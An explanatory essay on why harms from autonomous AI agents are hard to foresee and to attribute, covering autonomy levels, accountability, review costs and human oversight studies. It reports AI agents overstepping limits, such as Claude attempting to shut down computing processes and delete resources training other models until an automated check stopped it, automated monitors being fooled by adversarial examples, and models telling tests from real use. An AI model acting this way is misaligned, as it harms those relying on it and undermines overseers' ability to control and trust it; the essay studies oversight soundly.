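# Harms from autonomous AI agents: why they are hard to foresee and hard to trace to anyone accountable

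## What an autonomous AI agent is and who stands behind it

An AI agent combines an AI model with software and tools so that it can choose and take several actions to pursue a goal. A chatbot can answer a question about flights to Lisbon, while an agent can search for the flights, compare them, fill in the passengers' details and pay. Companies sell agents that write software, browse the web and file expenses, and their users often don't approve any of the individual steps.

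Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) write that autonomy amplifies the good and the bad that AI can do, makes harms both more important and more difficult to anticipate, and makes accountability for what AI systems do harder to trace. They cite Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) for the claims about anticipation and accountability. That paper, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, argued that people should look for such harms in advance instead of reacting to them. Whether these claims are true depends a good deal on what "agent", "autonomy" and "accountability" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

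### How an agent works

There is no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that researchers use the word for systems that merely call a tool, systems that pursue a multi-step objective alone, and systems that adapt over time. OpenAI's definition stresses independence in accomplishing tasks on someone's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* also distinguishes an AI agent from "agentic AI", which generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a larger task. Most of these definitions include a goal, some freedom over the steps, and the ability to act on something outside the conversation.

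Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until the task is done or it needs a person. The company's example is a request to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent has no script telling it to consult the expense policy. But because it does not have the cap amount, it might ask whether to fetch the policy from the shared drive, and then use it to revise the claim.

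Four components make this possible. The model supplies the language and reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails under which the model runs; it might, for example, require the agent to flag any expense above a hundred dollars. Tools connect the model to email, a calendar or a payment service; without them, it could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files and systems the agent can access. Anthropic complains, with some justification, that policy debate concentrates on the model when behaviour depends on all four components.

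Tools usually also need credentials, such as a password, a stored payment card or an access key. A booking made with a company's login appears to come from that company, and the website that receives it may have no way to detect whether a person or a program made it.

People give a machine a goal and leave the steps open mostly because specifying every step would defeat the purpose. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless to the public if each passenger had to specify every action on the way to the destination. The taxi must also make split-second decisions, with no time to consult anyone. In the terms of Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the passenger keeps "goal autonomy" and the vehicle gets "solution autonomy". The line between the two can blur when the goal is broad.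 Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report back, and whether it can hire other agents, so the agent has to proceed on some assumption about each.

### Agency, autonomy and moral agency

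Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, so that even a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little of it. Chan and colleagues take a similar line and name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
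- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

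Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, looks through the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic to find the papers and compile the document. The user doesn't have to say which papers are relevant, and may not get the chance to.

That second system scores high on underspecification, since nobody told it which papers to read. It also plans, because what it reads first affects what it looks for next. Its directness of impact is modest, because a poor literature review does little damage until a person relies on it. If the same system had a payment card and were told to organise the conference where the review will be presented, its mistakes would affect hotels and airlines before anyone read the review. The four characteristics can vary independently, which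 is a good reason to assess them separately.

Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, many of which run for long periods with no human operator, the usual test of autonomy in robotics. But these robots work only inside the factory, and their actions affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues conclude that such robots are autonomous but lack agency. Since they don't treat agency as all-or-nothing, it would be more consistent to say that the robots have very little of it. The robots do act directly on the world, but they mostly lack underspecification because engineers have set their movements in advance.

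Feng and colleagues use a software example to distinguish agency from autonomy. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for the user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy. When considering potential harm, it helps to ask both how much a system can do and how much of that it does without a person stepping in.

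Neither idea implies free will. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) state in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that by "autonomy" they mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. Similarly, verbs like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for what a program computes.

Moral agency is a separate question, because a moral agent can have duties and deserve blame for neglecting them. Chan and colleagues set this question aside and insist that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility away from people. Critics doubt that agency and moral agency can be kept separate, and some of them call AI agency a myth that hides the humans who built the system. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit a similar warning from 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote that people would use the computer as a scapegoat, blaming it as if it were a moral actor. Chan and colleagues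 share this concern, but they argue that people who rule out machine agency by definition will fail to notice when they are handing over their own. Their argument seems right for the narrow sense of "agency", but it helps less with ordinary speech, where "the agent did it" may be accurate and still sound like an excuse.

In economics and law, "agent" also means someone who acts for somebody else, the principal. Kolt finds both traditions useful for thinking about AI. The economic one fits fairly easily, since it deals with what goes wrong when one party delegates a task to another that has different information. But the American common-law definition he cites describes a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and software does not obviously qualify.

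### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The better-known levels of driving automation descend from that scale. Feng and colleagues based their scale for AI agents on the role left to the user. They described how an agent would behave at each level given the same model, tools, computer and request, which was for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

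1. *Operator.* The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when asked and offers code completions.
2. *Collaborator.* The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
3. *Consultant.* The agent leads and asks for advice, for example on which part of the literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
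4. *Approver.* The agent turns to the user only when it cannot continue alone: it has hit a failure, it needs a password, or the next action is consequential enough to require a sign-off.
5. *Observer.* The agent makes every decision. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Because the model stays the same throughout, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before each action. Somebody therefore chooses how much autonomy an agent has, however good its model is.

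The scale describes an agent's design, however, not how people use it. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything is an observer in practice. Feng and colleagues raise this as an open problem, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests. It responded by adding a mode to Claude Code, its programming agent, in which the user reviews the whole plan before the agent acts. This probably improves the review, but the user approves a strategy and may never look at the individual actions.

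The scale also doesn't account for anyone other than the user, even though an agent at any of the five levels can affect people who never asked for its services.

### The people and organisations behind one agent

In an invented case, Marta, who works for a small engineering firm, asks a travel-booking agent to get twelve colleagues to a conference in Lisbon for less than €9,000. Air fares are high that week, so the agent reserves refundable rooms at four guesthouses for overlapping dates, waits for the fares to fall, books the flights and then cancels three of the reservations. One of the cancelled bookings was at Rui's guesthouse. He has already turned other guests away, and a dozen of his rooms stay empty for the week. Nobody had told the agent to hold rooms the group would not use, or told it not to.

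At least five parties had a role in making those reservations, and a sixth was affected by them. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The builder is the company that turned the model into a travel agent by writing its instructions and connecting its tools. A tool provider runs the reservations platform that the agent used. The deployer is the engineering firm, which put the agent to work and holds the account it runs under. The user is Marta, who gave the agent the task. Rui is an affected party, meaning anyone the agent harms, including people who never agreed to deal with it.

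| Party | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and built-in limits | The model's known weaknesses; the text passing through the model, if it also hosts it; not the bookings themselves |
| Builder | The agent's instructions, tool connections and default permissions | How its own software behaves; little of how the developer trained the model |
| Tool provider | Which requests its platform accepts, and on what terms | The requests and the accounts they come from; not the goal behind them |
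| Deployer | Whether to use the agent at all; the account, the payment card, the spending limit | Bills, account activity and whatever records the builder supplies |
| User | The goal, and any approvals the agent asks for | The plan and messages on the screen |
| Affected party | Nothing about the agent | The reservations, the cancellations and the empty rooms |

Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models can fail but not how people will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know how the models can fail. The companies in between, which customise the model, are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) observes more generally that each party can usually see and control only the components it manages. More diligence by the developer would not fully solve this, because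 some risks arise only after someone has combined a model with particular tools in a particular setting (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Rui's loss, for example, required a model that plans ahead, a platform with free cancellation, and a tight budget.

The records are split among the same parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent runs on the deployer's or builder's computers and sends each request for reasoning to a model hosted elsewhere. The host, often the developer, logs the text, time and account of each request but does not see what the agent then does in the world. The victim sees the agent's actions but cannot see which account sent the requests.

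Users have more control over agents in some products than in others. Anthropic lets users mark each type of action as always allowed, blocked or in need of approval, which may be more control than average. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports that a brief from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, finds that users typically cannot find out what permissions their agents hold or revoke them.

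One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains models and sells finished agents, so it is both developer and builder. A hobbyist who assembles an agent from free software on a home computer is its builder, deployer and user. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analyses 1,901 AI incidents using categories from the European Union's AI Act, and under its coding rules a company that tests its own unreleased system is that system's deployer.

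Two papers that assign responsibility to "the deployer" may be referring to different companies. Under the AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, which in Marta's case is her firm. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that adapts the model, which in her case is the builder, and call the firm the user. Chocron and colleagues use "operator" for someone who both builds the agent and holds the account.

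### Traceability, accountability, moral responsibility and liability

When Rui asks who did this to him, he could be asking several different questions, and answering one may not help answer the others.

An action is traceable when someone can use records to follow it back to the parties and decisions that produced it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a security principle from NIST, the American standards institute, that an action should be traceable to the entity on whose behalf it occurs. For Rui, that means tracing a cancelled reservation to Marta's firm, which Chocron and colleagues call agent attribution. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, that the records should let an investigator reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced the behaviour. Such records would help with failure attribution,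 which means finding the step that made the run go wrong and, in a system of several agents, the agent responsible for it. An investigator could easily succeed at agent attribution and fail at failure attribution, or the reverse.

Accountability is a relationship between people or organisations. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator or employer. The forum can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences.

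Suppose the builder has kept a complete log of every search, reservation and cancellation. Rui writes to ask what happened, and the builder ignores him. He has no contract with the builder and no regulator takes an interest, so the agent's actions are fully traceable but nobody is held accountable for them. Now suppose the reservations platform demands an explanation from Marta's firm and threatens to close its account, but the builder deletes its logs after a week. The firm has to answer to somebody who can punish it, but it is accountable only in a limited sense because it can't explain why the agent held the rooms.

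Moral responsibility concerns whom it is fair to blame or praise for an outcome. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or be punished for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse the two, and that focusing narrowly on who must pay compensation leaves out much of why responsibility matters. According to the same entry, philosophers still disagree about what distinguishes moral responsibility from related concepts and whether only humans can bear it.

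Even so, blame and legal liability can easily occur separately in Rui's case. If Marta watched the reservations pile up, understood what they would do to a small guesthouse, and let them stand because they cost her nothing, she deserves some blame. But she and her firm may still owe Rui nothing if the platform's terms allow free cancellation and no law forbids what happened. Under different terms, the account holder might have to pay for any late cancellation, whatever the reason. If an airline then scraps its flights overnight and the agent cancels the rooms within minutes, the firm owes Rui for the week even though nobody connected with the booking behaved badly.

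In all these versions the agent's actions caused the empty rooms, but that alone doesn't determine who must explain what happened, who deserves blame or who pays. Philosophers are most troubled by the version in which Marta never saw the reservations, every company took reasonable care, and no one could have expected the agent to hoard rooms. Rui has still lost a week's income, but there may be no person who can fairly be blamed for it, a supposed situation known as a responsibility gap.

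## Why greater autonomy increases both benefit and harm

Marta's agent got her colleagues to Lisbon within the budget because she had left the steps to it. It also held rooms at Rui's guesthouse because she had left the steps to it. Feng and colleagues call autonomy a "double-edged sword", and Anthropic concedes that the autonomy which makes its agents useful also gives them more room to misread what a user wants. The reasoning behind both remarks has three premises:

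1. Delegation is valuable because nobody has to specify or approve each step.
2. The same freedom widens the set of actions the agent may take, and it removes a check on them.
3. Speed, the number of copies and long running times multiply good and bad actions alike.

Therefore benefit and harm grow from the same source.

If Marta had specified every step, the agent could have done only what she had already thought of. It would not have held rooms at four guesthouses, but it might also not have waited for the fares to fall. If she had approved every step, she could have asked why a party of twelve needed a third guesthouse, but she would have spent her afternoon reading booking requests. A careless human assistant might have made the same reservations, but a human arranges one trip at a time, while a travel company can run thousands of copies of an agent overnight.

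Harm could grow from the same source as benefit and still remain much smaller. It could also fall on different people, as it did here when the firm got cheap flights and Rui was left with empty rooms.

### The cost of checking every action

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. Without review, it does something harmful about once every five days. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each action and catch 90% of the harmful ones, that falls to once every 50 days. But reviewing a day's actions takes 16.7 hours, so a single agent needs slightly more than two people reviewing for a full eight-hour day without a break.

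Now suppose the deployer runs 50 of these agents.

| | One agent | Fifty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful actions without review | One every 5 days | 10 a day |
| Harmful actions with review | One every 50 days | One a day |
| Time spent reviewing | 16.7 hours a day | 833 hours a day |

The deployer would need about 104 full-time reviewers, and its agents would still take a harmful action every day. Fifty agents do the same amount of harm per useful action as one, so if one is worth running, fifty probably are too. However, with fifty agents, a rate of harm that a small firm might never notice results in harm every day.

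Whether review is worth paying for depends on how much the harmful actions cost. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, *h* the average cost of a harmful action and *r* the cost of reviewing one action. Review pays for itself when *c* × *p* × *h* > *r*. If reviewers cost €30 an hour, *r* is €0.25, and with the numbers above, review pays for itself only if the average harmful action costs more than about €2,800. Deleting a customer database would easily cost more than that, unlike booking the wrong hotel room. A deployer will also tend to count only the losses it has to pay for, which leaves out Rui's.

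The example overstates the time review needs, because it treats every action as equally suspect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude, the company's model, to classify 998,481 actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A reviewer who checked only those would look at 16 actions a day for one agent, which takes eight minutes, and could cover all fifty agents in under seven hours. This is probably the best way to reduce review time, but it works only if the harmful actions are among those that look irreversible. Every reservation at Rui's guesthouse was refundable, and the harm came from the reservations in combination, which a reviewer can't see by checking one action at a time.

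The example is also too optimistic because it spreads the harmful actions evenly over time. Fifty copies of one model have the same weaknesses and may well make the same mistake at the same time, so an average of ten harmful actions a day could mean none for a month and then 300 at once.

### What people gain by delegating

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure directly how much work agents can take over. It gave agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model at high effort, while the other models in the comparison scored between about 18% and 21%. Even the best agent still did worse than the professional on more than half of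 the projects, and a client who delegates all of them has to find out which ones those are.

Agents have also rewritten very large programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to the programming language Rust in 11 days. In November, Engineer's Codex reported that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. The engineer who led most of that work estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Neither project could have moved that fast if a person had needed to approve each edit.

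It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from autonomy and how much from better models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action of the company's programming agent. Business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes. This is some evidence that approvals slow people down, although the customers who switched early may already have been the busiest. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is better evidence about capability than about autonomy, because the index scores finished projects and does not compare levels of supervision.

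Some of the benefit of using agents comes from keeping people involved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes earlier research in which collaboration between people and agents improved performance, although in simulations the extra communication added steps. Delegation seems to be valuable because people don't have to approve every step, but that doesn't mean they would benefit from approving none.

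### How people supervise agents in practice

The imaginary reviewer in the example above catches 90% of harmful actions, and real reviewers appear to do much worse. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, but that rate alone is weak evidence of poor review because most requests are safe. A perfect reviewer in the example would approve 99.99% of requests.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.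 A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request gets through 50 in 25 minutes.

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the 16.7 hours of daily review in the example would reduce harmful actions from one every 5 days to one every 5.8 days. The average harmful action would have to cost about €18,000 for review to pay for itself. The experiment probably exaggerates people's carelessness, since the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative. Still, users of the real product reject 39% of Claude's plans and only 3% of its individual requests, so they seem to pay more attention when there is something substantial to judge.

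More careful review also misses a lot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults made the automatic tests fail, and others passed unnoticed. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that the tests didn't catch. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

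Participants were more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

Working developers have mostly stopped trying to watch everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. These developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched while it worked. When reviewing, they relied on four shortcuts:

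- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know themselves.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on that developer's understanding of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the amount of work that review takes supports their view. However, a developer who trusts the tests will miss faults like the hidden ones in the programming experiment. The people interviewed also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to leave without live monitoring than a job that runs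 all night. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the dilemma by saying that following an agent too closely makes the user "more of a maintainer of AI".

Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users monitoring the agent instead of approving its actions. That is plausible, but 17% of the interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only about a third supplied missing context or corrections. The figures also don't measure how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

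In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect supervision to get worse over time. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who hand over a task stop practising the skills they need to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever output is confident and easy to skim, later models will produce more output of that kind.

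Much of their evidence on declining skills concerns other kinds of automation or relies on self-reports, and the feedback loop is a prediction. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues addresses part of the question. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so losing the skill would matter a great deal. But frequent users of agents were neither better nor worse at finding faults than infrequent users. With 36 participants, this is weak evidence against a decline, and it gives no sign that practice with agents makes people better at supervising them.

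### Whether autonomy is what does the damage

Removing a check increases harm only if the check was working. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. In the example, an automated check with this catch rate would let through one harmful action every 45 days and use none of the reviewer's time.

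Results from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, and a model did the grading. More importantly, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that an agent can become more autonomous, in that no person approves its steps, while doing less harm. The second premise should therefore say that autonomy removes a check unless something at least as good replaces it.

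Automated monitoring can miss harmful actions. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the check with examples designed to fool it, it missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. A program that looks for destructive commands may also not flag a refundable booking. It would need information about who else the booking affects, and Marta herself may not have had that information.

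Another objection is that harm comes from an agent's access rather than its autonomy. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent could run unsupervised for years without hurting anyone, while an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, the agent that attacked a real software project had live internet access. Broad access can put a lot at risk. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude tried during a long session to shut down processes across roughly two thousand computing units and delete resources that were training other models, but an automated check stopped it.

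Access does limit what an agent can damage, and it is often easier to restrict than autonomy. A rule against holding more than one hotel at a time would have protected Rui better than asking Marta to approve every booking. But autonomy still matters. An agent that can reach the bank account is much safer if it has to wait for an attentive person to approve each payment. Serious harm generally requires an agent that can reach something valuable, is capable enough to affect it, and meets no effective check before it acts. Removing any one of these conditions can be enough to prevent the harm.

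Capability is harder to separate from autonomy because in practice people increase them together. A better model makes fewer mistakes on a given task, so people give it harder tasks and watch it less. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and regards these figures as upper bounds. But autonomy can also grow without a gain in capability, as Anthropic's data on uninterrupted runs suggests. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand runs went from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the increase was smooth instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. At least part of it probably came from people trusting the agent with more, which fits Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a decision.

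### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that people should always keep some control. They collected claims about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy and efficiency, and considered how each value changes as a system becomes more autonomous. They found that greater autonomy increases risks to accuracy, privacy, safety and security, but could improve efficiency, assistance and relevance. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms.

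They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This example is a good reason to keep people in charge of rare decisions that could be catastrophic, when they have independent information to check. It is less relevant to someone clicking through hundreds of permission requests a day.

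The analysis shows which way risks and benefits move as autonomy increases, but not by how much, so it cannot establish that the risks outweigh the benefits. Its claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit also fits poorly with its finding that each increase in autonomy makes an agent more useful as an assistant.

What a ban on "fully autonomous" agents would cover depends on how the term is defined. Mitchell and colleagues define it as being able to write and run code beyond predefined constraints, and few people would defend building such a system without safeguards. But the top level of their scale describes any system that creates and executes new code, which programming agents routinely do. An agent that writes a new program and asks permission before running it would be at the top of their scale but only at the approver level of Feng and colleagues' scale. A ban based on the broader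 description would cover products already in wide use, including many that run in closed environments where they can do little damage.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss some arguments for full autonomy. Fully autonomous systems might teach researchers about human intelligence or compensate for human irrationality. Some people also expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should remain under some human control. None of these arguments shows that the benefits require giving up the ability to stop the system.

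*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that the dangers are real, but defends agents that act within a scope their users have delegated, with authenticated credentials and a duty of loyalty to those users. On this view, the more pressing issue is whether large platforms may shut such agents out. The disagreement with Mitchell and colleagues is limited, because an agent that must stay within a delegated scope is not fully autonomous in their sense.

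*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) calls fully autonomous agents premature because they could be both unsafe and ineffective in complex settings. The Remote Labor Index has risen since then, which considerably weakens the objection about effectiveness but does little to answer the one about safety. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) raises a concern that better performance would not settle, which is that people may want to make certain trade-offs between values themselves even if agents become able to make them. Whether a cheaper trip justifies tying up a small guesthouse's rooms could be one of those trade-offs, and Marta never had the chance to decide it.

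The case for graded autonomy is that different tasks call for different amounts of it. Feng and colleagues recommend keeping the user in charge of high-stakes work that requires expertise, while even a mediocre agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined job. They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers know how much an agent does without its user. These certificates would still have to account for the agent's tools and access, since the user's role alone is a poor guide to the damage an agent could do.

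Anthropic opposes requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes, because it would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic benefits from that position, but its own experiment and the arithmetic of review support it. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues likewise want developers to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement. They also want deployers to rotate reviewers, make them practise the work without AI, and plant known errors to see whether they catch them.

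They disagree more about whether better tools will be enough. Anthropic emphasises that people should be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters, while Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will stay alert and skilled enough to do so. Actions that finish in seconds and cannot be undone need to be checked beforehand, because even an alert person would intervene too late. A reviewer who sees 16 requests a day has a much better chance of reading them than one who sees 2,000.

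## Why harms from autonomous AI should be foreseen before deployment

A person who approves each of an agent's steps can stop a bad one without having predicted it. If Marta had been approving the bookings, she could have stopped the agent from hoarding rooms. When nobody reviews the steps, either someone thinks of the problem beforehand or Rui discovers it afterwards. This is the simplest reason to think foresight matters more as agents become more autonomous.

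Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reach a similar conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she reads every reply before it goes out, she might as well not have the agent. If she only occasionally reviews its general behavior, she may learn that it told a journalist about unpublished work only after the article appears. So they want her to do much of her supervising before the agent starts, by writing down rules, values and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. She would then revise these after inspecting what it did. She needs to have thought about confidentiality in advance, but she doesn't need to predict which email would go wrong.

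### The trend towards more agentic systems

In 2023, when few people had used an AI agent, Chan and colleagues argued for anticipating harms before deployment. To show that systems were gaining the four characteristics of agency, they started with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Before 2013, it worked mainly in a few simple settings. Ten years later, such systems had beaten the world champion at Go, collected diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations and, combined with a language model, reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game that requires negotiation. The designers had not specified how to do any of these tasks.

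Companies were also using such systems. Google was using reinforcement learning to control the cooling of its data centres, and Amazon had applied it to its supply chain. AutoGPT, a program that chained calls to the model GPT-4, could pursue a goal on a user's computer. Chan and colleagues expected this trend to continue even without a technical breakthrough, because larger models trained on more data kept getting better. But they said they were not claiming that systems much more agentic than those in development would arrive soon.

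They turned out to be too cautious. The research group METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every 4.7 months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but the doubling time would still be about 5.5 months at the bottom of that range and 3.5 months at the top.

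In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported that AI capabilities were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports continued exponential growth on some tasks but weaker results where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

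Kolt dates OpenAI's first agent, a program that used a web browser to order groceries and book flights, to January 2025. Only about a year and a half earlier, when the 2023 paper appeared, comparable systems were mostly still in development.

### Five forces behind the trend

Chan and colleagues gave five reasons to expect companies and governments to keep building more agentic systems. One was money, since a system that needs less human help is cheaper to run and, because nobody prescribes its method, can find solutions that a person would not have considered. There is now strong evidence of this financial pressure. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed in September 2026 that AI development must slow down. Many investors responded by selling shares, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

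Military advantage is another incentive to deploy more agentic systems. If one country's armed forces adopt one, others may feel they have to follow, even if they consider it unsafe. In 2026, public debate focused more on national rivalry than on weapons. Business Today reported that President Trump insisted on keeping the American lead over China. His insistence supports the idea of a race but is little evidence of what either country's forces have deployed.

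Scientists also pursue these systems out of curiosity and for prestige. The 2023 paper quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who found the prospect of discovery "too sweet" despite his fears about how governments would use AI. The influence of these motives is hard to test separately from that of money, because the most prestigious projects now tend to bring in the most money.

Chan and colleagues were too pessimistic about regulation. They called the development of agentic systems effectively unregulated, with no clear possibility of regulation in the near future. The European Union's AI Act has since made human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks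 in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices by law.

The fifth force was "emergent agency", meaning agency that appears as models improve without anyone designing it. For example, researchers had found that a model reasoned much better if they told it to think step by step. Emergent agency seems to have mattered less than expected, since companies went on to build agency deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of improvements to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. It also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which their developers presumably did not want.

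### The expected harms and the record by late 2026

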